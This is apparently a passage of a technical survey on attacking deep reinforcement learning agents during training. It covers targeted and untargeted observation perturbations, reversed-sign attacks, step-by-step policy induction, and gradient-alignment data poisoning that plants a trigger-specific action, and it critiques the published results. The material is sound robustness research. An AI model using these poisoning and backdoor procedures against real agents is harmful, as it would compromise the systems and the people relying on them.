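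Kos and Song found that recomputing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. Their agent's weights were fixed, though, so the perturbation only had to work on new frames, not on a new network. Small gaps between action values probably add to the attacker's difficulty. Schaul and colleagues found less churn under an algorithm that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Since small gaps also make an agent easy to attack, the perturbations that need the smallest budget may be the first to stop working as the network changes.

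### Whether early attacks act as extra exploration

If an attack on a poor policy sometimes moves the agent to a better action, it might help the agent learn, as exploration does. Schaul and colleagues offer some indirect support by arguing that churn is itself a form of exploration. They trained a variant of DQN with ε set to 0 after the first 2% of training, and it still performed well across a range of Atari games. When they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour by letting the target network choose the actions, performance often collapsed.

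Churn is expected to favour actions that are nearly the best and to produce consistent behaviour over several steps. An epsilon-greedy agent instead makes isolated random moves, which the next greedy action tends to undo. FGSM also favours actions with nearly the highest value, so in that respect it resembles churn more than random exploration.

In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) built an exploration rule on a similar idea, giving an action more weight the further its estimate falls below the best one. With the estimates in the worked example and a temperature of 1, the weights are 43% for "stay", 29% for "left" and 28% for "right". On CartPole, a single small task, they report steadier training than with epsilon-greedy exploration and better resistance to a trained adversary. Both this rule and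 Korkmaz's method change the action directly, not the observation.

An attack affects learning differently from exploration. Once its exploration rate has fallen, an epsilon-greedy agent usually takes its greedy action and finds out whether its estimate was right. Under a fully successful attack, it almost never takes that action, so it can take longer to correct a mistaken estimate or confirm a correct one.

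Any benefit is also likely to be temporary. If "left" is the better action and the attack keeps pushing the agent towards it, the attack will start pushing the agent away once it has learned to prefer "left". What the agent learns also depends on whether its buffer stores the true observation or the perturbed one. This issue doesn't arise with exploration, which changes the agent's actions but not its observations.

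The idea that early attacks help by making the agent explore is plausible but untested. A fair test would compare the attacked agent with one that sees clean observations but has its greedy action swapped for its second choice equally often. If the two learned at the same speed, exploration would be enough to explain the benefit.

### Measuring the attack's success as training proceeds

Behzadan and Munir found that FGSM's success rate on Pong declined slowly, by about one point per 100,000 observations. They also tested the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes the most influential pixels, and its success rate stayed at 100% throughout. The decline was therefore specific to FGSM's single gradient-sign step of fixed size, and the network hadn't become hard to fool in general.

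The measurement was also imprecise. With only 100 observations per test and a true success rate of 90%, chance would typically move the result by about three points. A one-point drop between two tests means little, although a steady decline over a whole run could be real. Behzadan and Munir also drew the observations from the agent's memory, which changes as the agent improves, so later tests may have used harder or easier screens.

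More importantly, they counted a success whenever the perturbation induced the intended action, and did not measure whether that action was worse. In the simple model above, the damage to a single decision is

success rate × (1 − e) × (np − 1)/(n − 1)

The invented figures below, for three actions, show how the success rate can fall while the damage rises.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
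|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Chance that the greedy action is optimal, p | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Exploration rate, e | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Drop in the chance of the optimal action | 0.02 | 0.65 |

To estimate p, a developer needs a way to judge actions that doesn't rely on the agent in training. They can use a fully trained agent from an earlier run, if one exists. If the simulator can save and restore its state, they can instead try every action from the same point and play each one out. Using the same saved observations in every test, alongside fresh ones, helps separate changes in the agent from changes in the observations.

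### How experiments have avoided the problem

Most experiments on training-time attacks begin with a policy that is already good. Kos and Song trained their Pong agent until it had achieved the optimal reward for several episodes, then retrained it with noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. Behzadan and Munir also waited until their Pong and Breakout agents played well before attacking them, and Behzadan and Hsu did the same on CartPole.

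Pattanaik and colleagues start adversarial training with a trained network and train it under attack for as many steps again. They gave the comparison agent, trained without attacks, the same total number of steps, so the gain in robustness didn't come from longer training. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* also describes adversarial training as retraining an already trained policy.

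This makes the greedy action a usable label, but it doesn't show what the same perturbations would do to an agent learning from scratch. In another of their January 2017 experiments, Behzadan and Munir attacked from the first observation, and the agent soon fell behind an unattacked one. They took the target actions from a separate policy they had trained to lose the game, so the attack didn't depend on the agent's greedy action being good.

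No one appears to have published a direct comparison between gradient-sign attacks that start at the first training step and the same attacks started after convergence. The nearest evidence is on backdoor attacks, which train an agent to misbehave when it sees a particular pattern. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of training passed before such an attack began, from none to half. When the attack began at the first step, performance on the normal task stayed low in all four test environments. Performance improved with a longer delay, and in most environments it came close to its best once the delay exceeded 40% to 50% of training.

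Backdoor attacks of this kind also alter the rewards or force the agent's actions, so perturbed observations alone might do less damage. But Fischer and colleagues warn that applying adversarial training directly to a DQN can stop it from learning to play at all. The threshold p > 1/n concerns only the agent's next action, and an attack that doesn't make that action worse can still harm what the agent learns from it.

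## Using value estimates to aim at the worst action

An untargeted attack succeeds whenever it changes the agent's action from the greedy one, even if the new action is almost as good. Pattanaik and colleagues define an adversarial attack more strictly, as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, meaning the one with the lowest Q-value at the true observation.

### The loss and what its proof covers

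Call the lowest-valued action a_w. The attacker turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, as before, and minimises

J(x̃) = −log p(a_w | x̃)

This is a targeted attack in which the agent's own value estimates determine the target action. The loss is the cross-entropy between the agent's policy and a hypothetical policy that always takes a_w. Every term except the one for a_w has zero weight, so the sum reduces to the formula above. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the perturbation that minimises J also maximises the probability of a_w.

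The proof is about the minimum of the loss, which an attacker with a small budget may never get near. A greedy agent also doesn't respond to the probability of a_w until a_w has the highest value. In the worked example, a_w is "stay". The gradient of J is about (0.447, 0.195). Both components are positive, so the attacker subtracts ε = 0.1 from both numbers in the observation and gets (0.4, 0.4).

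| Action | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Aiming at "stay": (0.4, 0.4) | Untargeted: (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Right | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Stay | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The softmax probability of "stay" rises from 0.246 to 0.262, so the loss falls as intended, but the agent still goes right. With the same budget, the untargeted attack makes it go left. A larger budget wouldn't help, since "stay" can never become more probable than "right" in this network.

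### Searching along the gradient

Pattanaik and colleagues don't rely on a single gradient step. They attack a double DQN, a variant of the DQN that chooses the action in the training target with the online network and takes its value from the target network. The search has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of J once and scale it to length 1. (Their budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, not each component.)
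2. Draw several random step lengths and move the clean observation against the gradient by each of them.
3. Find the action that the agent would take at each of these candidates.
4. Look up the value of that action at the clean observation. Keep the candidate with the lowest value, provided it is below the value of the greedy action.

A simpler version doesn't use the gradient and instead tries random noise in all directions. If no candidate qualifies, the published pseudocode never assigns a perturbed observation, so an implementation should return the clean observation.

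In the worked example, every candidate along the gradient leaves the agent going right. Random noise does better, because about 19% of the points within 0.1 of the observation make the agent go left. Ten random draws therefore have an 88% chance of including at least one of these points. Noise works here because the example has only two inputs, too few for random changes to cancel out as they do on an Atari screen.

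If the same network chooses and scores actions, the check in step 4 provides no independent evidence that the action it selects is bad. The greedy action has the highest score by definition, so any change of action passes. The check only confirms that the action has changed and picks the lowest-valued action among those the search reached.

### Results on small tasks and on Atari

Pattanaik and colleagues compared their attacks with the earlier FGSM attack on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and rocking an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient search did the most damage, followed by random noise with the check. Both did more damage than FGSM, and more than an attack that followed the gradient of J for as many steps as the others had samples but never checked the result. Since random noise with the check beat this unchecked gradient attack, much of the gain probably came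 from the checking. The agents had finished training, and they observed only four numbers in the pole task and two in the car task.

Targeting the lowest-valued action was usually the less effective attack on Atari. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked trained DQNs on seven games and averaged each score over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | ε | No attack | Untargeted | Lowest-valued action |
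|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 |

A likely reason is that these budgets are often too small to make the agent choose its lowest-valued action. With a larger budget, in Wang (2022), *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, aiming at the worst action did more damage than the untargeted attack in all three games tested. Wang allowed changes of 4 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.016, more than 15 times the largest budget in the table. In Boxing, aiming at the worst action reduced the score from 99 to −9, while the untargeted attack reduced it to 11. The two studies also differ in other ways. Wang's agents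 used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method without Q-values, so Wang treated the least probable action as the worst.

An attack may be unable to make the agent choose the action with the lowest estimate, so a developer can try a targeted attack for each action in turn, from the lowest estimate upwards, and stop at the first success. In the worked example, the attack fails for "stay" and succeeds for "left". This method takes at most one attack for each action other than the greedy one.

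### A half-trained agent

Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the agent's Q-values are near-optimal. They note that this holds for tabular Q-learning as training time goes to infinity, but that nobody has proved it in general for neural networks.

If the assumption fails, aiming at the lowest estimate can help the agent more than an untargeted attack does. In the previous section's case where "stay" is really the best action, if an attacker were able to reach that action, the targeted attack would raise the agent's expected value from 0.04 to 0.94, while the untargeted attack raised it only to 0.22.

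But the attack can work even when the value estimates are far from optimal. It lowers the chance that the agent takes the best action as long as the lowest-ranked action is less likely to be the best than the top-ranked one. The invented figures below, for three actions, show why this condition can hold early in training.

| Chance of being the best action | Top-ranked | Second | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
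| Untrained | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Early | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Half trained | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Well trained | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

An untargeted attack usually makes the agent take the second-ranked action. In the "early" row, this would help the agent, while aiming at the lowest-ranked action would harm it slightly. In the "half trained" row, the untargeted attack lowers the agent's performance by 5 percentage points, and aiming at the lowest-ranked action lowers it by 30. Value estimates are therefore most useful to an attacker when the network has learned which actions are bad but still misranks the good ones.

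### Continuous actions and the true state

A robot's actor outputs torques, so there is no list of actions to rank. The attacker can instead follow the critic's gradient towards a lower value. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, writes this attack as

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π[xᵏ − α · sign(∇Q(x⁰, π(xᵏ)))]

Here x⁰ is the clean observation, π(xᵏ) is the action the actor takes at the perturbed one, and the gradient is with respect to xᵏ. The formula corrects the version of Pattanaik and colleagues, who took the gradient of Q(xᵏ, π(xᵏ)). That gradient has an extra term that moves the observation towards situations the critic rates as bad. The perturbation changes the robot's action but not the situation it is in, so the attacker should evaluate the action at x⁰.

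A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the critic is Q(x, a) = x − (a − x)², so the best action equals x, and the actor slightly overshoots with π(x) = 1.1x. At x⁰ = 0.5, the action is 0.55 and its value is 0.4975. With ε = 0.1, the corrected attack raises the observation to 0.6, which changes the action to 0.66 and lowers its value at x⁰ to 0.4744. The uncorrected gradient lowers the observation to 0.4, because the critic gives small x a low value. The action becomes 0.44, with a value of 0.4964 at x⁰, so this attack reduces the value by only about one-twentieth as much. The original algorithm partly compensates by choosing among its samples according to their value at x⁰, but it still searches in the wrong direction.

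Even the corrected attack needs a good critic that takes an action as input, and PPO learns only the value of a state, V(x). An attacker can instead search for the observation with the lowest V, but the actor may respond to that observation with an action that is good at x⁰.

### Two ways round a poor critic

Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't use the agent's own critic. The first, Robust Sarsa, holds the policy fixed, runs it, and trains a separate critic on the results by minimising

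L = Σ [r + γQ(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]² + λ · Σ max [Q(x, â) − Q(x, a)]²

The first sum is ordinary Sarsa learning. Its target uses a′, the action the agent took next, whereas Q-learning uses the best action, so the critic estimates returns under the agent's actual policy. In the second sum, â ranges over actions close to a, for example within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. This penalty, weighted by λ, keeps the critic's estimate from changing sharply when the action barely changes. Without it, errors in the critic's estimates may mislead the attack. Training gradually widens the range of â from zero. The attacker tries several values of λ and keeps the critic that produces the most damaging attack.

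The second attack, Maximal Action Difference (MAD), uses no critic at all. It looks for the observation that moves the policy furthest from its clean output, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two action distributions. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise of fixed size σᵢ to each action component πᵢ, this means maximising

D(x̃) = Σᵢ [πᵢ(x) − πᵢ(x̃)]² / σᵢ²

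The table gives average rewards for PPO agents on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The budget on normalised observations was 0.05 for the walker and 0.075 for the other two.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowest V(x) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
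| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

Minimising V did almost nothing to two of the three robots, so a developer who tested with that attack alone would have called them robust. The penalty on the Sarsa critic made the attack much stronger against the hopper, whose reward under attack was 2,757 without it. Against the humanoid, the attack was stronger without the penalty, giving a reward of 716 compared with 1,036 with it. The combined attack minimises a weighted sum of the critic's value and −D. The weight on the critic's value is a setting to tune, since rewards may be on a much larger scale than D.

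Sun and colleagues found the same order of attack strength on four simulated robots. Robust Sarsa did more damage than MAD on each, and adversaries trained by reinforcement learning did more damage than either.

For an agent in training, the two attacks have different weaknesses. MAD measures how much the action changes but not whether the change is harmful, so with a poor policy it has the same fault as the untargeted attack. Robust Sarsa doesn't require a good policy, because even a bad policy can have an accurate critic, which shows which actions would make the policy do even worse. But the critic describes one fixed policy, and the agent's policy keeps changing, so a developer would periodically have to freeze a copy of the agent, collect episodes with it and train the critic again. The published tests cover only fully trained agents.

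The episodes should also be free of attacks. Wang warns that value estimates for the clean policy could be highly inaccurate if they come from episodes in which the agent acted on perturbed observations. The agent's own critic has the same problem whenever the agent trains under attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a later method, WocaR-RL, which trains an extra action-value function for the worst case alongside the ordinary one.

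### Hardening can make the estimates worse

Adversarial training may make the value estimates that these attacks rely on less accurate. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz compared ordinary double DQNs on Atari with ones hardened by the method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises a network if a small perturbation could change its top action. Korkmaz forced each agent to take its second-ranked action in a growing share of steps, which should lower the score only slightly if the ranking is accurate. The hardened agents lost more of their score than the ordinary ones. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's loss stayed below 55% of the possible drop even when Korkmaz changed a large share of its actions.

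Korkmaz hypothesizes that hardening emphasizes keeping the top action ranked first more than getting the values right. Because the test measures the score of the whole episode, the hardened agents may instead rank actions equally well but recover less easily from a mistake. The experiment also covers the second-ranked action, not the lowest.

Wang's figures show the same pattern. Aiming at the worst action beat the untargeted attack in all three games on ordinary agents. On agents hardened in three different ways, it was weaker in seven of nine comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. A hardened agent may therefore withstand this attack because its value estimates rank the actions misleadingly, or because the attack can't make it choose the lowest-ranked action, and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

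### Using the whole action distribution

Instead of betting on one action, an attacker can minimise the agent's expected value over all of them:

Σ_a p(a | x̃) · Q(x, a)

Wang starts from this quantity and then removes the need for Q. If a policy is the best possible one that still keeps a given amount of randomness, its probabilities are a softmax of its values, so log p(a | x) equals Q(x, a) divided by a positive constant, plus a term that is the same for every action. The attacker can then substitute log p for Q and maximise

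−Σ_a p(a | x̃) · log p(a | x)

This moves probability towards actions that are unlikely under the clean policy. In seven of Wang's nine combinations of game and hardened agent, it did more damage than both the untargeted attack and the worst-action attack. The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign but still ascends the gradient, so anyone copying it needs to restore the sign. The substitution holds only for an optimal policy. Wang acknowledges that the policy may be unrelated to the values early in training, but expects the two to become consistent as training proceeds.

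For an agent that acts greedily, the result also depends on the softmax temperature. In the worked example, minimising the expected value with T = 1 leads to (0.4, 0.4), where the agent still goes right. With T = 0.1, "stay" has almost no probability and hardly affects the gradient, so the attack leads to (0.6, 0.4), where the agent goes left.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, apply the idea to continuous actions. They argue that an attack on one sampled action achieves little, because the agent can take a neighbouring action with much the same effect. Their attack maximises the Bhattacharyya distance,

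−ln ∫ √(π(a | x̃) · π(a | x)) da

which is zero when the clean and perturbed distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. They tested it with ε = 0.1 on trained agents driving a simulated car.

| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| PGD on a sampled action | 23.0 | 40.9 | 7.0 |
| Best earlier attack | 20.3 | 33.8 | 6.5 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 20.0 | 33.4 | 5.4 |

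On average, the reward fell 18.67% further than under the best earlier attack. Most of that average comes from Button, where the extra drop was about 45%, compared with 7% and 5% on the other two tasks.

Duan and colleagues also found the Bhattacharyya distance stronger than the KL divergence on Button. For normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the KL divergence is D/2 and the Bhattacharyya distance is D/8, so their gradients have the same signs and a gradient-sign attack takes the same steps with either. Any real advantage must come from policies whose spread depends on the observation. Like MAD, the attack does not account for harm. Duan and colleagues also assume that the policy has converged.

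### Choosing a loss as training proceeds

Korkmaz's forced-action test can show when the value estimates are good enough to use. On clean observations, a developer can force the lowest-ranked action at a small share of steps and compare the loss of return with the loss from forcing random actions equally often. As long as the two losses are about the same, the estimates can't guide an attack. No published experiment compares these losses at successive stages of training, so the choices below rest on the arguments and test-time results above.

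| Stage | Loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked action does no more harm than a random one | None that relies on the agent's own values or policy | The ranking carries too little information |
| It does more harm, but the greedy action is often wrong | The lowest-valued action within reach; for continuous actions, a Sarsa critic trained on a frozen copy | An untargeted attack may lead to a better action |
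| The policy is good and the budget is small | Untargeted | The worst action is often out of reach |
| The policy is good and the budget is larger | Expected value or cross-entropy over all actions; Robust Sarsa for continuous actions | The attack can reach worse actions |
| The agent has been through adversarial training | Several losses, including one that doesn't use its critic | Its values for non-greedy actions may be less accurate |

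## Attacking what the agent learns instead of its next action

Nearly every loss described so far scores a perturbation by the agent's next action, so it depends on an estimate of which actions are good. An attacker who wants to spoil the final policy doesn't need that estimate. The agent can act normally throughout training, as long as its updates produce a policy that fails later.

### Reversing the sign

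The simplest attack of this kind changes one symbol in the gradient-sign formula. Fischer and colleagues keep the loss J = −log p(a* | x), where a* is the greedy action, but subtract the perturbation instead of adding it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This makes the agent rate its current choice more highly. In the worked example, the gradient's signs are (+1, −1), so with ε = 0.1 the observation becomes (0.4, 0.6).

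| Action | Clean: (0.5, 0.5) | Ordinary attack: (0.6, 0.4) | Reversed sign: (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Right | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Stay | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The lead of "right" over "left" widens from 0.05 to 0.18. The agent goes right, as it would have without the perturbation, and its training score looks normal. The attack is meant to cause harm when the perturbation stops. Fischer and colleagues describe the effect as an "illusion of successful training".

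The paper gives this intuition but no detailed mechanism. One possible mechanism is the effect that Kurakin and colleagues saw in classifiers, where a one-step perturbation revealed the label used to make it. Here the perturbation reveals the agent's own preference, and a network that learns to rely on that hint loses it on clean observations. Another is inflated training targets. If the reward is 0 and the next observation is the one in the table, the reversed attack raises the highest value estimate there from 0.65 to 0.70, which raises the target from 0.585 to 0.63 with γ = 0.9. Targets won't be inflated everywhere, because the loss favors a wider gap between actions rather than higher values.

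Neither mechanism requires "right" to be a good move. If it's a bad move, the wider gap makes the agent less likely to switch away from it by chance after the next update, which could slow learning further.

Fischer and colleagues applied the one-step version with ε = 0.004 while training DQNs for 4 million frames. They then tested the agents on clean observations. The table gives the average over 15 games, with the standard deviation.

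| Game | Trained without attack | Trained under the reversed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 ± 0.65 | 21.73 ± 1.70 |
| Boxing | 95.87 ± 8.00 | 84.80 ± 10.62 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 ± 13,596.14 | 7,066.67 ± 9,685.60 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 ± 239.23 | 220.00 ± 213.47 |
| Pong | 20.20 ± 2.85 | 20.46 ± 1.06 |

The result is convincing only in Freeway, where the drop in score is about 24 times the standard error of the difference. The drop in Boxing is about three times the standard error. In Road Runner it is only about half the standard error, though it looks large. Agents in that game tended to clear one level and then score close to nothing on the next, so the average depends heavily on luck. The attack did not visibly lower scores in Pong or Bank Heist.

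These error estimates also measure only the variation between games played with one set of weights. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and two DQNs trained identically from different random initial weights can differ by more than the gap in Boxing.

The way the weights were chosen also makes the table harder to interpret. Fischer and colleagues played one validation episode after every ten training episodes and kept the weights with the highest validation score, but they don't specify whether the validation episodes were perturbed. If they weren't, this procedure selected the weights that the attack had harmed least, and the table understates the damage to the final agent. If they were, it favoured weights that depend on the perturbation, and the table may overstate the damage.

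The paper also does not report the attacked agents' scores with the training perturbation switched on, which its claim of an "illusion" depends on. To support that claim, the Freeway agent would need to score near 33 with the perturbation and 22 without it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training under the reversed attack can lower clean performance, as it clearly did in one of the five games.

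There was also a side effect that an attacker wouldn't want. Under a four-step PGD attack at test time, the ordinary Freeway agent scored 0, while the agent trained under the reversed attack scored 22.53, about the same as on clean frames. The reversed attack made agents somewhat more resistant in the other four games too. Some of the lost performance may therefore be the usual price of learning from perturbed images, which would have little to do with the reversed sign. (The Robust Student-DQN, the defence that the paper proposes, scored 32.93 on Freeway after the same training attack.)

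### Inducing a policy chosen in advance

Behzadan and Munir, in their January 2017 attack on Pong, took the target action from outside the agent altogether. They called the method policy induction. It has a preparation stage, which the attacker completes before the target starts to learn:

1. Train a DQN on the same game with the reward reversed, so that it earns +1 for each point it loses. This gives a policy that is good at losing.
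2. Set up a replica of the target's network with random weights, including a frozen copy to serve as the replica's target network.

The attacker then repeats a cycle at every step of the target's training:

1. Observe the target's latest transition (x, a, r, x′).
2. Look up the action that the losing policy would take at x′.
3. Use the replica's frozen copy to compute a small perturbation of x′ that gives this action the highest value.
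4. Train the replica on the transition with the perturbed x′, so that it keeps pace with the target.
5. Pass the perturbed x′ to the target as its next observation.
6. At fixed intervals, refresh the replica's frozen copy.

The perturbation pushes the agent towards the losing action at the next step. It also changes the training target r + γ · max Q(x′, a′), in which the losing action now gives the maximum.

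Besides the reward function, the attacker needs to know the format of the observations and roughly how often the target refreshes its frozen copy. Behzadan and Munir expect an attacker to guess the network's architecture from the type of input, for example a convolutional network for images, and say it could estimate an unknown reward function from the target's behaviour. The game delivered its screen eight times a second, so the attacker had to finish each perturbation within an eighth of a second, delay the observation, or predict it.

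#### How well perturbations transfer between Q-networks

The attack works only if perturbations computed on the replica also work on the target. To test whether perturbations transfer this way, Behzadan and Munir applied the ones from their measurements of attack success during training to a second network with a similar architecture. More than 70% of the perturbations affected the second network, for both FGSM and JSMA.

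The conditions favoured transfer because the second network had trained on the same memory as the first. "Affected" may also be a looser test than "induced the action the attacker wanted". If 70% of perturbations do induce that action, an agent with three actions and an exploration rate of 0.1 takes it at least 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1/3 of the time, or 66%. At an exploration rate of 0.55, this minimum is 50%.

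#### The Pong result

For the full attack, Behzadan and Munir used JSMA on every observation. Once the attacked agent had fallen behind the unattacked one, it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir (2017) described the experiment again in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* and put the point of divergence at 12 epochs. The unattacked agent reached a winning average of only 51% against a simple computer opponent.

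The result doesn't show whether the agent learned a bad policy. The perturbations never stopped, so the low scores could also come from an attacker who steered a reasonable policy into a bad move at each step.

There is some reason to suspect steering, because the attack leaves the rewards alone. Each time the agent follows the losing action and concedes a point, its replay buffer stores that action with a reward of −1. Q-learning then lowers the action's value at the perturbed observation, and the attacker has to find a new perturbation that restores it. A test could separate the two explanations by stopping the attack partway through, switching off learning, and letting the agent play on clean frames. Neither paper reports such a test.

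A developer with a simulator can copy the useful part of this design, but needs one extra training run to produce the losing policy. The replica is unnecessary with white-box access.

### Perturbations chosen for their effect on the update

Policy induction still works by influencing the agent's actions. An attacker who can alter the data between collection and learning can choose perturbations solely for their effect on the agent's weights, without interfering with its actions.

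*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes changing the stored training data from changing the environment or the policy that collects the data. It lets the attacker change only the stored states and rewards. The learner could easily notice a change in the stored actions because it chose them itself. Changes to the flags that mark the end of an episode are easier to detect than changes to states or rewards, and have less influence.

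Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, alter only the observations. Their attacker picks one observation z that the agent doesn't meet in training and one action b that it should take there. Everywhere else the agent should play well. The attacker's loss is

J_adv(θ) = −log π_θ(b | z)

where θ stands for the weights of the policy. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient g of the training loss. If h is the gradient of J_adv with respect to the same weights, one training step of size η changes the attacker's loss to approximately

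J_adv(θ − ηg) ≈ J_adv(θ) − η · (g · h)

So whenever g and h point in similar directions, the agent's own training brings it closer to the misbehaviour. The attack, gradient alignment, perturbs the observations in a training batch to minimise

1 − (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. No pixel may change by more than ε. Foley and colleagues minimise this by PGD, and keep the perturbed batch with the lowest value. Each step has to work out how a change in a pixel alters the gradient for the weights, so it takes more computation than a step of the earlier attacks.

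The worked example shows why this can succeed. Suppose the agent observes (0.5, 0.5), goes right and catches the ball. The training target is 1 and the current value is 0.65, so the error is 0.35. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 · 0.35 · (0.5, 0.5) to the weights for "right", which also raises the value of "right" at a different observation, z = (0.9, 0.1).

| Observation used in the update | Error | Rise in the value of "right" at z |
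|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.0126 |
| (0.5, 0.5), clean | 0.35 | 0.0175 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.0232 |

An attacker who wants the agent to go right at z would record (0.6, 0.4). The calculation doesn't use the agent's greedy action, so it doesn't matter whether the current policy is good. One update achieves little because "left" leads "right" by 0.47 at z, so the attacker has to repeat this many times.

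#### Results on Breakout and Seaquest

Foley and colleagues attacked agents trained with PPO, which discards its data after learning from it. The attacker therefore has to make new perturbations for each version of the policy, which requires the policy's current weights. The researchers trained ten agents for each action they wanted to induce.

In Breakout, the attack induced each of the four actions at z with a budget of only one colour level out of 255, without lowering the agents' overall performance. But clean agents chose all four actions about equally often at z, which suggests that the choice hardly mattered.

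In Seaquest, clean agents at z moved up and right while firing 72% of the time, and went left or down at most about 0.1% of the time. They averaged a reward of 1,696 per episode. Foley and colleagues perturbed 25% of the training data.

| Action to induce | Probability at z, ε = 1/255 | Reward | Probability at z, ε = 8/255 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77% | 1,126 | 93% | 948 |
| Down | 30% | 951 | 66% | 858 |
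| Down-left | 79% | 927 | 85% | 842 |
| Up-right | 76% | 1,979 | 88% | 2,139 |

The attack worked as intended at z, but inducing any action unlike the agent's usual one reduced its reward by between a third and a half, which a developer would probably notice. It also perturbed a quarter of the data, which is more than the "very small fraction" mentioned in the paper's conclusion. That description fits another of the experiments better, in which perturbing 5% of the data in Breakout made agents take the chosen action when a translucent watermark covered a quarter of the screen. They did so with a probability of at least 97%, averaged over 1,024 observations.

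The attack failed when Foley and colleagues computed the perturbations without the victim's weights. They used a separate Breakout agent and poisoned all of the victim's training data at ε = 8/255, but the victim never chose the intended action. They suspect this was because the two agents were at different stages of training and had started from different random weights, and propose computing the perturbations on many agents at once. A plausible explanation for the contrast with the 70% transfer on Pong is that two networks that have learned the same game can share weaknesses in how they process an image, but the gradients for their weights may have little in common.

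#### The same idea applied to learned world models

Some agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts the result of each action. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, extended gradient alignment to world models. Their attack first searches for a false model that stays close to the true dynamics but leads the planner to poor decisions. It then alters some of the recorded next states so that training pulls the victim's model towards the false one. An extra term in the loss keeps each alteration about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors, so that it doesn't stand out.

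After the victims had learned from a million clean transitions, Hu and colleagues altered up to 10% of the 5,000 transitions used for fine-tuning. Average return fell by 4% to 25% across 12 simulated control tasks, with the largest drop, from 637 to 478, for a running dog. In ten of the tasks, the attack did more damage than a version that used random perturbations instead of the false model. In the other two, the random version did more damage, slightly in one and considerably in the other.

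Common defences did badly. A detector that accumulates prediction errors along a trajectory performed at about chance on the two tasks for which Hu and colleagues give figures. The detector did much better when they relaxed the limit on the size of the alterations. On a walking humanoid, discarding the transitions with the largest errors made the attack stronger, perhaps because the filter removed clean data.

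These attacks altered the model's internal encoding of each state, and in the main experiments the attacker had the victim's weights. A recorded state appears twice in a trajectory, as the outcome of one step and the start of the next, so changing only one copy leaves a visible mismatch. When Hu and colleagues changed both copies, the attack still lowered the humanoid's return from 868 to 784.

### Relabelling observations at random

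An agent that knows how an attacker has altered its observations can sometimes undo the change. For instance, if every screen in the catching game is mirrored, the agent only has to flip it back. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) proposes choosing the alteration at random, so that even an agent that knows the attacker's method can't tell which alteration it faces.

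Suppose the paddle's controls are either normal or reversed, with equal probability, and the agent must learn which by playing. Before training starts, the attacker flips a coin and, if it lands heads, mirrors every screen throughout training. If the agent presses "right" and sees the paddle go left, the controls may be reversed or the screen may be mirrored, and both explanations fit everything it sees during training. When it later plays on an unmirrored screen, its policy has a 50% chance of moving the paddle the wrong way.

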